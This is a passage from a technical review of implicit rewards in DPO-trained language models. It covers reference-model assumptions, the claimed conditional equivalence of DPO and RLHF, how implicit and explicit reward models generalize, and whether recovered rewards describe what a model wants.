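If an analyst chooses the wrong reference model, the recovered reward will include the effects of other training. For example, developers often train a model to imitate good answers before they train it on preferences. An analyst who uses the original network as the reference, instead of the copy made between these stages, will count the effects of imitation as reward. Raheja and Pochhi add that the implicit reward is undefined for answers the reference model gives zero probability, and unreliable for answers it gives very low probability.

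A wrong β is less harmful, because it only rescales the gaps. Developers can partly check the assumptions by training two copies with different penalty weights. If both reach the optimum, doubling β doubles the gap between any two answers' log ratios.

### The conditional equivalence of DPO and RLHF

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO depends on a further assumption, which is that the RLHF-optimal model gives the preferred answer in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The optimum satisfies

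trained log-odds = reference log-odds + β × reward gap,

where the log-odds are those of the preferred answer against the rejected one. If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the reward gap cannot make up the difference. In the three-answer example, the reference log-odds of A against C are −1.95 and the reward gap adds 1.03, leaving −0.92. The assumption fails although people prefer A.

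Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the assumption holds for every pair in the data. They argue that the DPO loss always falls as the log-odds rise, so DPO pushes the log-odds towards infinity, whereas RLHF stops at a finite value that may be negative. They acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind the implicit reward is valid whether or not the assumption holds.

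This conclusion is too strong, because whether DPO matches the RLHF optimum depends on whether the data reflect how often people disagree, not on the sign of the log-odds at that optimum. Suppose A beats C in 74 percent of the recorded comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The DPO loss is then lowest when the model also predicts 74 percent, which it does at the RLHF optimum, where the log-odds are −0.92. If A instead wins every recorded comparison, DPO pushes the log-odds towards infinity, and it does the same for pairs where the RLHF optimum favours the preferred answer. A reward model fitted to such one-sided data would also grow without limit.

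The paper is more convincing about a practical danger, which is that a model can reduce the DPO loss while remaining more likely to produce the rejected answer, and the training signal weakens as the loss falls. For a pair with reference log-odds of −46.7 for the preferred answer over the rejected one, and a penalty weight of 0.1, the factor that scales the training signal starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally probable.

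For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a penalty weight of 0.1, the assumption failed for 45.5 percent of the pairs in a standard preference data set. The reward gap added only 0.20 to the log-odds on average, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of this spread probably comes from length and wording, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. We would expect a failure rate near one half if the reference log-odds had little to do with quality. Training the reference model on rejected answers from 40 percent of the data raised the failure rate only to 60 percent.

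The proposed remedy, *constrained preference optimisation* (CPO), adds to the RLHF objective a bonus for raising the log-odds of preferred answers. The resulting loss requires the implicit reward of the preferred answer to exceed that of the rejected one by an extra margin proportional to 1/π_ref(preferred) + 1/π_ref(rejected). This margin would be enormous for an answer of several hundred words, so a practical version has to rescale the probabilities.

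CPO scored 32.6 percent on Arena-Hard, a test of conversational ability on difficult prompts, compared with 28.9 percent for DPO. Its advantage was larger when Yang and colleagues started from the deliberately worsened reference models. On AlpacaEval 2, another conversational test, CPO's win rate, adjusted for length, was 24 to 28 percent, compared with 15 to 17 percent for DPO. Anyone recovering a reward from a CPO-trained model must subtract the margin first, because the log ratios combine people's preferences with a bonus that the developers added.

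### How well implicit rewards predict new preferences

The usual test measures how often the reward is higher for the preferred answer in pairs judged by people or a stronger model. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The score doesn't depend on β or on the constant for each prompt.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference data set at a time and tested on held-out pairs from the same source and on five other data sets. On pairs from the same source, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, and the explicit model was ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On the other data sets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 percent. Across five kinds of change between training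 and test data, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to rate a model's new answers, then trained the model on those ratings. After two rounds, the model won 13.9 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 when an explicit reward model had supplied the ratings, and 11.1 percent when the implicit reward had supplied them.

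One reason for poor predictions is that some answers may never appear in the preference data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the DPO loss can have many minimisers. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the data contain only comparisons in which the first beats the second. Any model that never gives the second answer and sometimes gives the first minimises the loss. If it gives the first 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent, the third answer has the highest implicit reward, although it appears in none of the comparisons.

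Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause in how the two rewards are built. An explicit reward model converts the network's internal representation of the whole answer into a single number, while the implicit reward adds up log ratios for individual tokens. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss, and measured average accuracy:

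| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

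The implicit reward did much worse than the explicit reward when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. It did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so it isn't simply weaker.

A simpler experiment isolated the effect of wording. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training rewarded four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward then ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues explain that raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another, even if both mean the same thing.

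They also tested the idea that implicit rewards do badly because the model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy on new networks, but the model generated no correct routes. This can happen because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, but the model will practically never give it.

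*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, which ranked 55.4 percent of pairs correctly. The explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70.0 percent correctly, but the two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using an implicit reward. *AgenticGen* (2026) reports similarly modest figures for advertising, where its implicit rewards agreed with the measured business performance of adverts for 56.5 percent of strategy pairs and 58.3 percent of draft pairs.

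### Rewards without a reference model

Some methods recover a reward from a single model using only log π(y|x). Leaving out the prior amounts to assuming a uniform one, as with any target distribution.

A uniform default over text could give every complete answer equal weight, whatever its length, or make every token equally likely at each step. Suppose a model gives a 10-token answer a log probability of −15 and a 20-token answer −28, with β = 1. If all complete answers have equal weight, the short answer's recovered utility is higher by 13. If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token adds ln 100,000, or about 11.5, to the log ratio, and the long answer's utility is higher by about 102. The ranking depends on which default we assume, and neither resembles how a language model writes before preference training.

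SimPO, a variant of DPO, avoids this bias by dividing an answer's log probability by its length. No fixed prior gives this reward for every model, because the implied prior would depend on the trained model's own probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore describe it as a heuristic that doesn't derive from RLHF.

Another approach treats ordinary text prediction as a series of choices. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 result on the *endogenous reward*. If the training text consists of nearly optimal choices, the network's scores for possible next tokens serve as Q, the value of taking an action and continuing optimally. Subtracting the value of the resulting state from Q gives a reward for each token. Adding these rewards over an answer cancels the intermediate values, as in potential shaping. If all finished answers have the same end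 value, the total is the answer's log probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method therefore ranks complete answers in the same order as utilities recovered under a uniform prior over them.

*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the endogenous reward is unique if we choose the compatible reward with the smallest norm. This rule has the same weakness as the earlier one, which minimised the average square.

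In practice, a reward of log probability favours the most predictable text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this the *triviality bias*. A model that maximises such a reward produces increasingly generic text, for the same reason that the chooser rewarded with log p(s) produced even more of the state that was already too common. The proposed correction compares a specialist model with a generalist one, so it again requires a reference model.

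### Does the reward describe what the model wants?

The implicit reward summarises how training changed a distribution. Being able to recover it does not support the further claim that the model *wants* high-reward answers. Yamashita and colleagues show that any model is the optimum for its own log-ratio reward, even a model damaged by adding random noise to its parameters. The damaged model's implicit reward is higher for whatever the noise made more probable.

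*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) looks for a short description of an RLHF-trained model's reward. It treats the model as an expert and represents the expert's reward as a weighted sum of interpretable features of the text. If a few weights could predict the model's answers to thousands of new prompts, it would be reasonable to call them the model's goals, at least by Dennett's predictive standard. But the fitting procedure imposes an extra penalty on rewards that rank toxic text above non-toxic text, so an apparent aversion to toxicity may come partly from the researchers' assumptions.

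The Hamiltonian cycle experiment also gives the claim some support, since training produced a distinction between correct and incorrect routes that carried over to new networks. But a model whose goal is to express agreement should value a paraphrase about as much as the original sentence, and the implicit rewards in Razin and colleagues' experiment ranked paraphrases in the wrong order. Those rewards seem to depend more on particular words than on meaning.

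The recovered reward also depends on what counts as habit. In the three-answer example, A has the highest implicit reward even though the model gives answer C half of the time, because the calculation treats everything the reference model did as habit, including any goals that earlier training may have instilled. With a uniform prior, C would have the highest reward. The reference model is the right prior for measuring what preference training added, but not necessarily for describing everything the model is disposed to pursue.

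Wanting something usually involves preferring some situations to others, but implicit rewards only compare answers to the same prompt. They don't show whether a model would rather discuss poetry or tax law, because the rewards for each prompt include their own unknown constant. Researchers could instead let the model choose between conversations, or between described outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they fitted utilities to models' choices. If implicit rewards predicted those choices regardless of wording, the case for interpreting the rewards as wants would be much stronger.
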